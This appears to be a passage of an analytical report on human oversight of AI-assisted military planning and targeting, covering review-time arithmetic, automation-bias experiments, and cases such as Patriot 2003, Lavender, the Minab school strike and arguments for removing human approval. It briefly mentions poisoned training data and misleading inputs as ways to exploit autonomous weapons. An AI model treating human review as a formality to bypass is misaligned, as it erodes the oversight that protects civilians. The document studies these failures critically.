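| Software plans, one person checks all ten | 0:08 | 30:00 | 5:00 | 35:08 |
| Software plans, five people check two each | 0:08 | 6:00 | 5:00 | 11:08 |
| Software plans, no check of the particular plan | 0:08 | 0:00 | 5:00 | 5:08 |

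(Times are in minutes and seconds.)

Three minutes may be too little time to check a machine's plan. A staff that has spent 16 minutes writing a plan already knows why it rejected the northern route, but someone who receives a finished plan has to work that out. If the check takes ten minutes, the cycle lasts about 15 minutes and the overall speedup falls to 1.6 times.

The plan also takes time to affect the opponent. If the aircraft need an hour to reach the target, the time from starting the plan to striking falls from 84 minutes to 68.

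### Checking fewer plans

The simplest remedy is for the software to rank its plans and for a person to check them from the top until one passes. The tools in DASH 2 ranked their options, and some gave reasons. Ranking was practically necessary because two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking one company's solutions at three minutes each would take more than 300 hours.

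Even a mediocre tool can save time this way. If 70% of its plans are valid and the checker always recognises a bad one, finding a good plan takes 1.4 checks on average and the cycle lasts about nine and a half minutes. This assumes the plans fail independently. If the software doesn't account for cloud, all ten may fail for the same reason, and the staff will have to start again after half an hour of checking.

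*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) suggests a variation for ground combat in which the software presents its evaluations one at a time while it searches for better plans. A commander can then act on an early plan or wait for a better one, depending on how urgent the situation is.

A commander who stops at the first workable plan does not compare it with the others, although Ohlund wanted many courses of action so that options would stay open as the situation developed. The ranking also becomes part of the decision. If it puts speed above the safety of aircrews, a commander with the opposite preference may never see the plan they would have chosen.

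In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund uses "human-on-the-loop" to mean that the computer recommends and ranks while people make the final decisions. But by the definitions used for weapons, the human is still in the loop if a person must approve every attack before it begins.

### Letting software check

Software can also test the plans before a person sees them. *IFPV* (2026) pairs a plan generator with a simulated opponent that tries to defeat each plan. The system improved mission success by 19.4% over a language model that wrote its plan in a single step. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army project to let commanders simulate courses of action during an operation. If such a tool cut ten plans to two in a few seconds, a person could check both and the cycle would take just over 11 minutes.

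But a simulation tests only what its designers put into it. If both the planner and the simulation leave out cloud, the infrared-guided weapon passes the test. Building the two separately, from different data, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where errors are costly, argues that someone accountable must verify the result of any delegated check, so the work eventually comes back to a human reviewer. This is less of a problem for narrow checks, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel, because people can test the checking software thoroughly beforehand. It matters more for questions of judgement. The software that graded the answers for Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues agreed with the majority of human planners on 78% of requirements overall but 64% of those concerning the most harmful mistakes, partly because of confusing wording.

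Better software also makes the remaining errors harder for people to find. If each plan takes three minutes to check, a person sees an invalid plan about every 10 minutes when 70% of the tool's plans are valid, but only about every 100 minutes when 97% are. Inspectors miss rare faults disproportionately often, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the problem.

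### Approving by category

A commander can avoid checking each plan by approving a category in advance, such as any plan that sends uncrewed aircraft against radar sites in a certain area. The software then issues orders for every plan that fits, and the cycle takes just over five minutes. Nobody checks the individual plans, so an unforeseen flaw goes straight into the orders. That may be acceptable for moving a tanker aircraft, which can turn back, but it is much riskier for dropping a bomb.

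It also matters whether the commander sets the category calmly beforehand or invents it because plans are piling up. An article in War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people in machine-speed systems will bundle decisions and defer too much to AI, keeping at best an illusion of control. DASH did not test that prediction over weeks of real fighting, when the temptation to bundle and defer would be greatest.

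In the example, removing the check saves three minutes. Software that drafted and sent the orders in one minute instead of five would save four minutes. The cycle would then last just over four minutes, with a person still checking the plan. A headquarters that wants more speed should therefore automate the orders before it removes the check.

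## When human approval stops being a check

Keeping a person in the planning cycle is worth the extra minutes only if that person would stop a bad plan. Human approval is a real check when four conditions hold:

1. The person has time to examine the case.
2. The person has information that does not come from the machine.
3. The person is able to refuse.
4. The person does refuse when the machine is wrong.

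Each condition can fail while a human still formally approves every launch. Suppose software at the fuel depot marks incoming objects as attack drones, and an officer has to press a button before an interceptor launches. If six objects arrive together, the officer may have five seconds for each one and press the button six times, and the log will record six human approvals. More time would not help if the only evidence on the screen is a red symbol drawn by the same software. An officer with a separate camera might see a light aircraft but fire anyway, because standing orders require firing at anything marked red or because the last officer who held fire lost their job. An officer with time, a camera and full authority may still see the red symbol first and then assume a blurred shape is a drone.

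An inspector can use duty rosters, data feeds and orders to verify whether people have enough time, information and authority. It is harder to find out whether they refuse when they should. A log of 1,000 approvals and no refusals could mean that the software made no mistakes or that people approved its recommendations without checking them.

### Minutes per target

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day, and a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work one 12-hour shift. Together they have 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per target.

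| Reviewers | Targets a day | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 3.6 |

These are upper limits, because people need breaks. Under the 70% rule for busy operators, 14.4 minutes becomes about ten. If two people have to review each target separately, it falls to about five.

A staff of 20 is realistic. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the targeting software Maven and 20 people to match a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Those 20 did the whole job of targeting, so fewer than 20 would have been free to review.

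A reviewer with ten minutes can probably compare a target's file with a recent satellite picture and look up the address, but a reviewer with three and a half minutes can do little more than read the file.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) tested what happens when cases arrive faster than people can handle them. Volunteers watched a simulated radar screen and followed rules to label objects hostile or harmless, which took 9 to 15 seconds per object. In each two-minute round they had 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to label, and the computer randomly labelled any they did not reach. The 18 participants with valid results became less accurate as the number of objects rose.

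A simple model came close to these results. It assumes that a person needs 12 seconds per object, and so examines ten properly and labels the rest at random. Someone who follows the rules identifies 87% of hostile objects correctly and mislabels 4.6% of harmless ones. With 15 objects, the model implies that the first figure falls to about 75% and the second rises to about 20%.

Much of that decline comes from the random labels, which the researchers chose for convenience. But a real headquarters also needs a rule for cases that nobody has had time to assess. If it treated them all as hostile, 36% of harmless objects in the model would be labelled hostile. If it left them alone until someone could assess them, lack of time would cause no wrongful attacks, although some hostile objects would get through.

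### Why people go along with a machine

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, as when an officer fires at a light aircraft that the software has marked red. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an officer ignores a drone that the software left unmarked.

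A review of earlier research, cited in the 2026 paper, found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Some trust is reasonable when a tool is nearly always right. But if only 1% of the 1,000 targets are wrong, at least ten of the 20 reviewers will finish a shift without seeing a wrong one.

Attention also declines during long periods of monitoring, even when no machine is giving advice. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A person who supervises an automated weapon has a similar job, with hours of correct engagements to watch and perhaps a few seconds to notice a wrong one. The Pentagon's targeting guidance of April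 2026 would create more of these jobs.

Knowing about the danger does not prevent it. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, admitted in an email that he had missed exits while testing its Autopilot driving software because he was absorbed in messages and calls. Kahn and colleagues, who tell this story, also recall the concern after the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 that automation was eroding pilots' skills. Target reviewers might lose skill in the same way. Reviewers who have only approved finished target files may not know where errors tend to occur, which people learn by building hundreds of files by hand.

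### Two experiments with very different results

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulations of drone strikes with 135 and 423 participants. In each of 12 rounds, participants spent about five seconds viewing eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which one it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

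The robot told participants it could make mistakes, and its opinions were in fact random. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their initial answers had been right 72.1% and 65.0% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, only 53.8% and 41.3% of their final answers were right.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and found much less deference. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, using the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, who had taken the same test in 2022.

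In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for age, sex, skill and AI background.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which cadets were already right and had nothing to change.

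Access to independent information probably explains much of the gap between the two experiments. In the aircraft test, participants could check the wings and tail against a guide. In the drone simulation, the symbol had disappeared, so they could compare the robot's answer only with a shaky memory. People who cannot check a machine's answer will often accept it, and telling them to be more sceptical does not give them a way to check.

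Neither experiment reproduces a targeting cell. The drone simulation used no military personnel and did not model real procedures. The cadets were volunteers who spent about 12 minutes on a survey and started out better than the public at identifying aircraft. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Training may still help. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft test to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Automation bias was highest among people who knew a little about AI. People who knew almost nothing were slightly more likely to distrust the advice, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore increase automation bias.

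People's accounts of their own trust are weaker evidence, because people who defer to a machine may not notice that they are doing it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, found that no participant who received a robot's advice mentioned following it blindly.

### Patriot crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The system had misclassified both aircraft as missiles.

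A Patriot battery can fire by itself while a person supervises, or it can pick out threats and fire only when a person orders each attack. In at least some of the 2003 incidents, the battery was in the second mode, and someone with the authority to refuse confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified aircraft.

The Army had done much to produce that result. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. Critics said its training had too many rote drills and too little practice in judgement, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that a series of human and machine failures had led to the incidents. The board also faulted the displays and software, so the crews probably had little good information they could use to challenge the system. They also had little time, because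 a real ballistic missile would have arrived very soon.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to help find suspected militants in Gaza. Intelligence officers, whose accounts Fortune (2024) summarises, said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list of potential targets at one point included as many as 37,000 people. The army reportedly knew the system was only about 90% accurate.

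According to an extract from the investigation in Longreads (2024), one officer normally spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The army reportedly did not require officers to find out why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. The sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

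If the accounts are correct, reviewers had neither enough time nor independent information. Twenty reviewers could get through 37,000 names in just over ten hours at 20 seconds per name, but would need 37 days of 12-hour shifts at 14.4 minutes per name. If the 90% figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, and a check that the target was male would have caught only the women among them.

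The army denied this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians. An intelligence official quoted in NZ Herald said an officer has to sign off every recommendation from such systems. These rules would satisfy at least the conditions on independent information and the ability to refuse. But the directives are only evidence of what the army required and do not show how long analysts actually spent.

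The 20-second figure is also open to doubt, because Kahn and colleagues judge that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute the army's use of Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. On that reading, the most important human decision was the commanders' choice, before any individual review, of how certain they needed to be. A more careful analyst would have had little effect, because a doubtful case could still meet the standard.

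Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) explores how the two accounts may be partly compatible. Twenty seconds could have been the whole review for some targets and only one stage for others. IEMed (2025) points out that outsiders cannot settle the matter because the army has not given them access to its systems. IEMed still concludes that the army used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it.

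### Maven and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest public account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

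Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staffs plan and coordinate attacks. Before the war, it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The school site went into Maven with an old label as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

The label was the original error. The school's site had once been part of a military compound, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls and a football pitch. A Reuters investigation cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) found that the school also had its own website and was active on social media.

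At least one person, an American analyst, had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. The warning may never have reached anyone who could act on it, which is a different failure from someone reading it and deciding to carry on.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, the staff most likely to ask about a school. The team at Central Command, which carried out the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve them. The officials could not tell whether a review would have caught the mistake.

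Reliance on AI was also a problem. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why. This resembles an error of omission, because people took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

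Palantir's reply is reasonable about the label, because people had entered it and failed to correct it. Military Times reported that former military officials also blamed humans, not AI. But a tool that makes a list in minutes also removes hours in which someone might have opened the file and questioned it. Relying on the software can therefore contribute to a mistake even if it doesn't malfunction.

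Independent information was the condition that most clearly failed at Minab. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of wrongly labelled sites. If they work from separate sources, all three will miss the same site only 0.8% of the time. If they all read the same outdated database entry, all three can miss the error, and a fourth reviewer reading that entry would add nothing. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. If such a draft relies on the same entry, it gives the lawyer reviewing it no independent source. No public finding establishes what part, if any, Claude played in the choice of the school.

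It is harder to say whether reviewers had enough time. A force that hits 1,000 targets in a day may have reviewed them over the preceding weeks, so the 14-minute calculation does not show how long reviewers had. The officials reported that the demand for an overwhelming first day had shortened the time for finalising targets, but nobody has published the number of reviewers or how long they spent. Anyone who looked outside the military's own records could have found the school's website in a few minutes.

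Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, maintains that people kept the final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. His claim addresses only whether people could refuse a target. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked the more useful question of whether a human had verified the target.

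Officials said in September that the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for months, but the report was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Newsweek found no release by 26 November. In a report published in September, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

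### When the crew is wrong and the machine is right

People also make terrible mistakes when the machine has given them the right answer. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

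The Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The crew apparently expected an attack and so took the aircraft for an attacker.

Aegis and Patriot have similar automatic modes, but Kahn and colleagues describe how the US Navy organised its crews very differently from the Army. Several sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and the Navy trained them to expect equipment failures. That arrangement protects against a faulty machine better than the Army's did. But scepticism towards machines is useful only if people can also recognise when the machine is right. The Aegis crew didn't, so the arrangement did not protect the airliner.

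A simple automatic check might have helped by comparing the crew's report of a descending aircraft with the radar's altitude readings and sounding an alarm when the two disagreed. The crew might have ignored the alarm under such stress, but they would at least have had a direct warning.

Palantir has since added a cross-check of this kind to Maven. The software re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the software has already caught some anomalies.

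Cross-checks can also help people spend their time where it is most useful. Suppose software flags 100 of the day's 1,000 targets as doubtful, and people still review all 1,000. If the 20 reviewers spend ten minutes on each of the other 900, they use 150 of their 240 hours. That leaves 90 hours, or 54 minutes for each doubtful target.

Some experimental evidence supports this approach. In a second test with 14 valid participants, Kaza and colleagues compared two ways of sharing work between people and software. Errors were less serious when the software sent people the cases where they were most likely to improve the result than when it chose cases without looking at the data. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) reached a similar conclusion in an online fact-checking experiment, where the best policy let the AI settle the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest.

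But the school at Minab might well have passed such a filter, because the database clearly labelled it as military. A cross-check, like a simulation that tests a plan, needs independent data, such as recent satellite pictures, public maps or a search for nearby schools. A cross-check can also weaken the human review that follows. Agarwal and colleagues found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, and reviewers who know that Maven now checks for old intelligence have more reason to assume that an unflagged target is sound.

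A headquarters can measure whether its reviewers still reject bad targets. Airports test baggage screeners by occasionally adding an image of a fictitious weapon to an X-ray picture. A targeting cell could likewise add a few files with known errors to the day's list, count how many the reviewers reject, and remove the approved ones before they reach a launch crew. If reviewers approve 15 of 20 false files, the headquarters knows it has a problem, even if every form is signed. The false files would also give reviewers a reason to keep looking on days when all the real targets are correct.

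## The argument that humans must leave the loop

Human review takes time whether or not it catches anything, and a force that meets a fast enough opponent may not have that time. Some officers and officials therefore argue that people will have to stop approving attacks. In steps, the argument is:

1. Automated decision cycles are much faster than human ones.
2. In some engagements, the faster side wins.
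3. Human approval costs that speed.
4. Some opponent will drop human approval.
5. Therefore, a force that keeps human approval will lose.

The conclusion is broader than the premises. If all four are true, a force that keeps human approval will lose to opponents that have dropped it in engagements decided by speed. It will lose the war only if those engagements decide the war. Much of the disagreement is about how many engagements speed decides.

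### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, then chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, described this future in a 2017 magazine article, "On Hyperwar". American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes their definition of hyperwar as a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop and responses become nearly instantaneous. In a book extract, *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, Husain and Allen predicted that people would make few decisions in the vast majority of the processes needed to wage war, a range that extends well beyond missile defence.

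*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese-language sources, found that some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) also expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat would become too fast for human cognition to keep up. Kania judged that the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take humans out of the loop, although it also valued human-machine cooperation and probably worried about control.

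Quoting the singularity as Chinese policy leaves out the other side of a Chinese debate. The theorists covered in CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* expect the advantage to go to the side that better combines human creativity with machine calculation. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025), even the army's newspaper has warned that autonomous decision-making may struggle in changing conditions where human intuition still matters.

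Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official who wrote the preface to Kania's study, still expects the singularity, but not soon. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that the incentives for speed would push people out of the loop over decades.

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives the fullest recent statement of the argument. It argues that software can shrink the observe and orient steps to almost nothing, but that the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person handles the decide step, so an opponent who removes that person would be orders of magnitude faster. The article limits this argument to a particular class of decisions and recommends that people keep making most of the others.

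Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, relied on the fourth premise in an interview for the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. He wanted a human in the loop as a rule, but also the ability to remove that person when necessary, because "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in April 2026 that the US military would soon have a new command for autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

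### Which engagements turn on seconds

The first premise is true of the decision step but less true of the whole cycle, since sensing and the interceptor's flight took up most of the time at the fuel depot. The second premise is therefore the one to examine case by case.

Missile defence is the clearest case for removing humans from the loop. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, describes a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. In an interview with the news site Pirate Wires, Michael described weapons in space that would have to distinguish missiles from decoys and then hit the missiles at five times the speed of sound. A missile at that speed covers roughly 150 kilometres in 90 seconds. If the sensors needed 15 seconds to confirm the track and the interceptor needed 60 to arrive, 15 seconds would remain for a decision. A person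 could press a button in that time but, with only a second and a half per object, could not sort one warhead from nine decoys.

Navies faced this problem decades ago. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, can find and shoot incoming missiles by itself once an operator switches it to automatic. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive in 2023, said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

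In fights between drones, crews sometimes have minutes to act and sometimes only seconds. *Om maskiner och manöver* (2026), an article by a Swedish warrant officer in Militär Debatt, relays figures from Ukraine's unmanned forces, which reported hitting 64,807 targets in October 2026, or one every 41 seconds. Of those targets, 13,706 were enemy drones. The rate combines many crews working at once, so it doesn't show how fast any one crew had to act. The same forces flew about 151,500 attack missions that month, and the crew on any one of them usually had minutes. Seconds matter in the last part of a chase, when the interceptor has to steer into its target, and when a tight group of drones reaches a single crew.

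The most famous evidence comes from the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, in which software flew simulated F-16 fighters at close range. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat seven rival programs and then defeated an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot had watched the earlier rounds and tried evasive manoeuvres, but never fired a shot, according to Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Against other programs, Heron's had shot down 213 opponents and been shot down 16 times.

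The conditions favoured the software. Aviation Week's *DARPA* explains that the software had perfect information about both aircraft, which let it exploit its precise control. A real pilot has to find the enemy first and may misidentify it. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, told Fortune (2020) that pilots never trust simulation alone.

DARPA then moved to real aircraft. In September 2023, software flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California, closing to within about 600 metres. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over. DARPA announced the flights in April 2024 but did not say who had won. The trials largely resolved doubts about whether such software could fly a real fighter safely at close quarters. They did not test whether it could tell an enemy from an airliner, because the opponent was known in advance.

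Software probably belongs at the controls in a dogfight, where fractions of a second count. But its advantage was in flying and aiming, so a person could choose the opponent and authorise the fight before it began without reducing that advantage. Tim Grayson of DARPA drew much the same lesson in Aviation Week, imagining pilots who leave the manoeuvring to AI and concentrate on managing the battle.

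In cyber operations, the time available to act is shrinking quickly. The Cipher Brief's article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projected an average of one hour for later in 2026 and one minute by 2028.

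Suppose a person takes 30 minutes to review a proposed repair. If attackers need a month to exploit the flaw, the review uses less than 0.1% of the available time. It uses 2% if they need a day and half if they need an hour, and it cannot finish in time if they need only a minute. The argument for removing human review therefore gets stronger as attackers get faster. But the defender also has to test the repair and install it on every affected machine, which can take far longer than the review. Quick approval also will not stop an attacker who found the flaw before anyone disclosed it.

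Many attacks don't have to be decided in seconds. The school at Minab had stood in the same place for years, and the attackers would have lost very little by spending an extra hour checking it.

### Approving a shot or approving a mission

The third premise is true when a person has to approve every shot, but mostly false when a person approves the mission beforehand, because that approval takes no time during the engagement. The Cipher Brief's point about the decide step applies only to a person who decides in every cycle.

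Michael asks who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Few people would, but using one doesn't require humans to leave the loop entirely. An officer can switch the laser on at midnight after checking that no friendly flights are due, and a sentry can stay ready to switch it off while it fires as fast as its software allows.

Approval in advance has a different drawback. It saves time during the engagement, but the force gives up whatever its people might have learned between the approval and the shot. Suppose an officer gives approval at midnight, and at three in the morning a helicopter carrying a wounded soldier diverts to the base. An officer approving each shot could have heard about the helicopter on the radio, but the officer at midnight could not have known about it. People would probably learn very little in the meantime over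 an empty stretch of sea, but they might learn a great deal over a city.

Supporters of the argument have a stronger case against approval that has become a formality, because it delays the force and adds no safety. The Cipher Brief's article compares such approval with Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans who formally entered changes to government computer systems on behalf of engineers in China. Many of the escorts did not understand the changes, so their presence satisfied the rule without providing a check.

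But a meaningless human check can be a reason to repair the check or to remove it. The article recommends either slowing or narrowing the system until the review is meaningful, or admitting that the system is autonomous and designing its controls accordingly. It also recommends treating reversible actions differently from irreversible ones. This distinction makes automation easier to accept in cyber defence, where somebody can reconnect a computer that software wrongly disconnected.

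### What opponents have fielded

Arguments for the fourth premise often rely on predictions instead of evidence. Britain's strategic defence review, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls competitors "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards", which may be right but is a prediction about their conduct. Michael likewise refers to what China could do.

There is little public evidence that China has fielded weapons with AI-based autonomy. In CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024), the think-tank analyst Jacob Stokes judged that none of the PLA's weapons then appeared to have meaningful autonomy based on AI. That judgment is two years old and may be out of date, and China would have reasons to hide such weapons. Still, a planner who assumes that China has already taken people out of the loop is relying more on its writings and technical capacity than on any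 known weapon.

Russia has given better evidence that some opponents will drop human approval. The drone that Russian operators sent towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia apparently chose its own aim point. The Financial Times also reports that Russia is thought to use Lancet attack drones autonomously, although how far people are involved remains unclear. The Zaporizhzhia attack doesn't show that opponents drop human approval for speed, because a petrol station doesn't move. The drones gave off no radio traffic, so a more likely motive was to leave Ukraine no link to jam.

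Ukraine has dropped human approval in some cases too. Its Saker Scout drone searches for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment, and can strike what it finds. The Octopus interceptor needs no approval for each intercept. But according to The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine, full autonomy is rare there, and most systems use autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or guide the last part of an attack.

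The fourth premise is therefore true in a limited form. Armed forces on several sides, including Western navies, already let machines fire without a person approving each shot. But there is no well-documented battle that a force lost because its people had to approve attacks. The closest case is that of the Ukrainian ground crews who sometimes lacked clearance to fire at Shaheds, and a cautious commander may have been the cause.

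An opponent that drops human approval may also become easier to fool. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists poisoned training data, misleading inputs and electronic warfare among the ways to turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness. The ten decoys that emptied the fuel depot's launchers exploited this weakness. The argument that we will lose to an opponent that drops approval assumes that the faster opponent still hits the right targets.

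### Ukraine's other reasons for autonomy

Much of Ukraine's own case for autonomous weapons has little to do with speed, though commentators often cite the war there as proof that combat has become too fast for people.

One reason for taking humans out of the loop is jamming. Horowitz describes how Russian jamming kept cutting Ukrainian pilots off from their attack drones, often close to the target. Ukraine responded partly with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, and partly with software that completes the attack after the link fails. If a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its link one kilometre from a truck that its pilot has already chosen, the software has to keep it on target for 40 seconds. The pilot had plenty of time to decide but is now out of contact with the drone.

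If the link fails ten kilometres out, the drone flies alone for almost seven minutes and may have to find a target itself. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to do this. Jamming can therefore also push people out of the loop, a problem that a cable or a better radio would help solve but a faster operator would not.

The other reason is a shortage of people. The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Front-line units have 50% to 60% of the troops they should have, and some have as few as 30%. Evacuating a wounded soldier takes one to three days. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, wants to get drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly from anywhere in the country and eventually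 through full autonomy.

Remote control already meets part of that need. In late 2025, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while soldiers controlled them from safety and reloaded them every 48 hours. Militär Debatt reports that Ukrainian ground robots carried out 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October 2026, more than four times the January total. None of those missions required a machine to choose a target.

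| Reason for autonomy | What the machine must do alone | What a person can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Identify and fire within seconds | Where and when the weapon may fire |
| Jammed radio link | Finish the attack | The target, if the link lasts long enough |
| Too few operators | Fly, navigate and hold position | Each target, from a safe distance |

A shortage of operators can eventually become a shortage of time, because one person directing 50 drones has less time for each. But a force in that position can launch fewer drones at once or let them queue for approval, while a ship's crew under missile attack cannot delay the missiles' arrival.

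### Wrong targets and the Anthropic dispute

A machine that fires quickly at the wrong object is worse than a slow one. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. The Financial Times reports a theory in the Latvian military that the drones were aimed at a Russian oil facility but locked on to the Latvian one after being jammed. If so, the recognition software may have correctly identified an oil facility, but in Latvia instead of Russia.

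Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience that ground combat is too confused for autonomous weapons. Ramos was commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 when, 20 hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but it fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is little clutter, but says that software calculates probabilities and cannot judge whether a child by the road is playing or planting a bomb.

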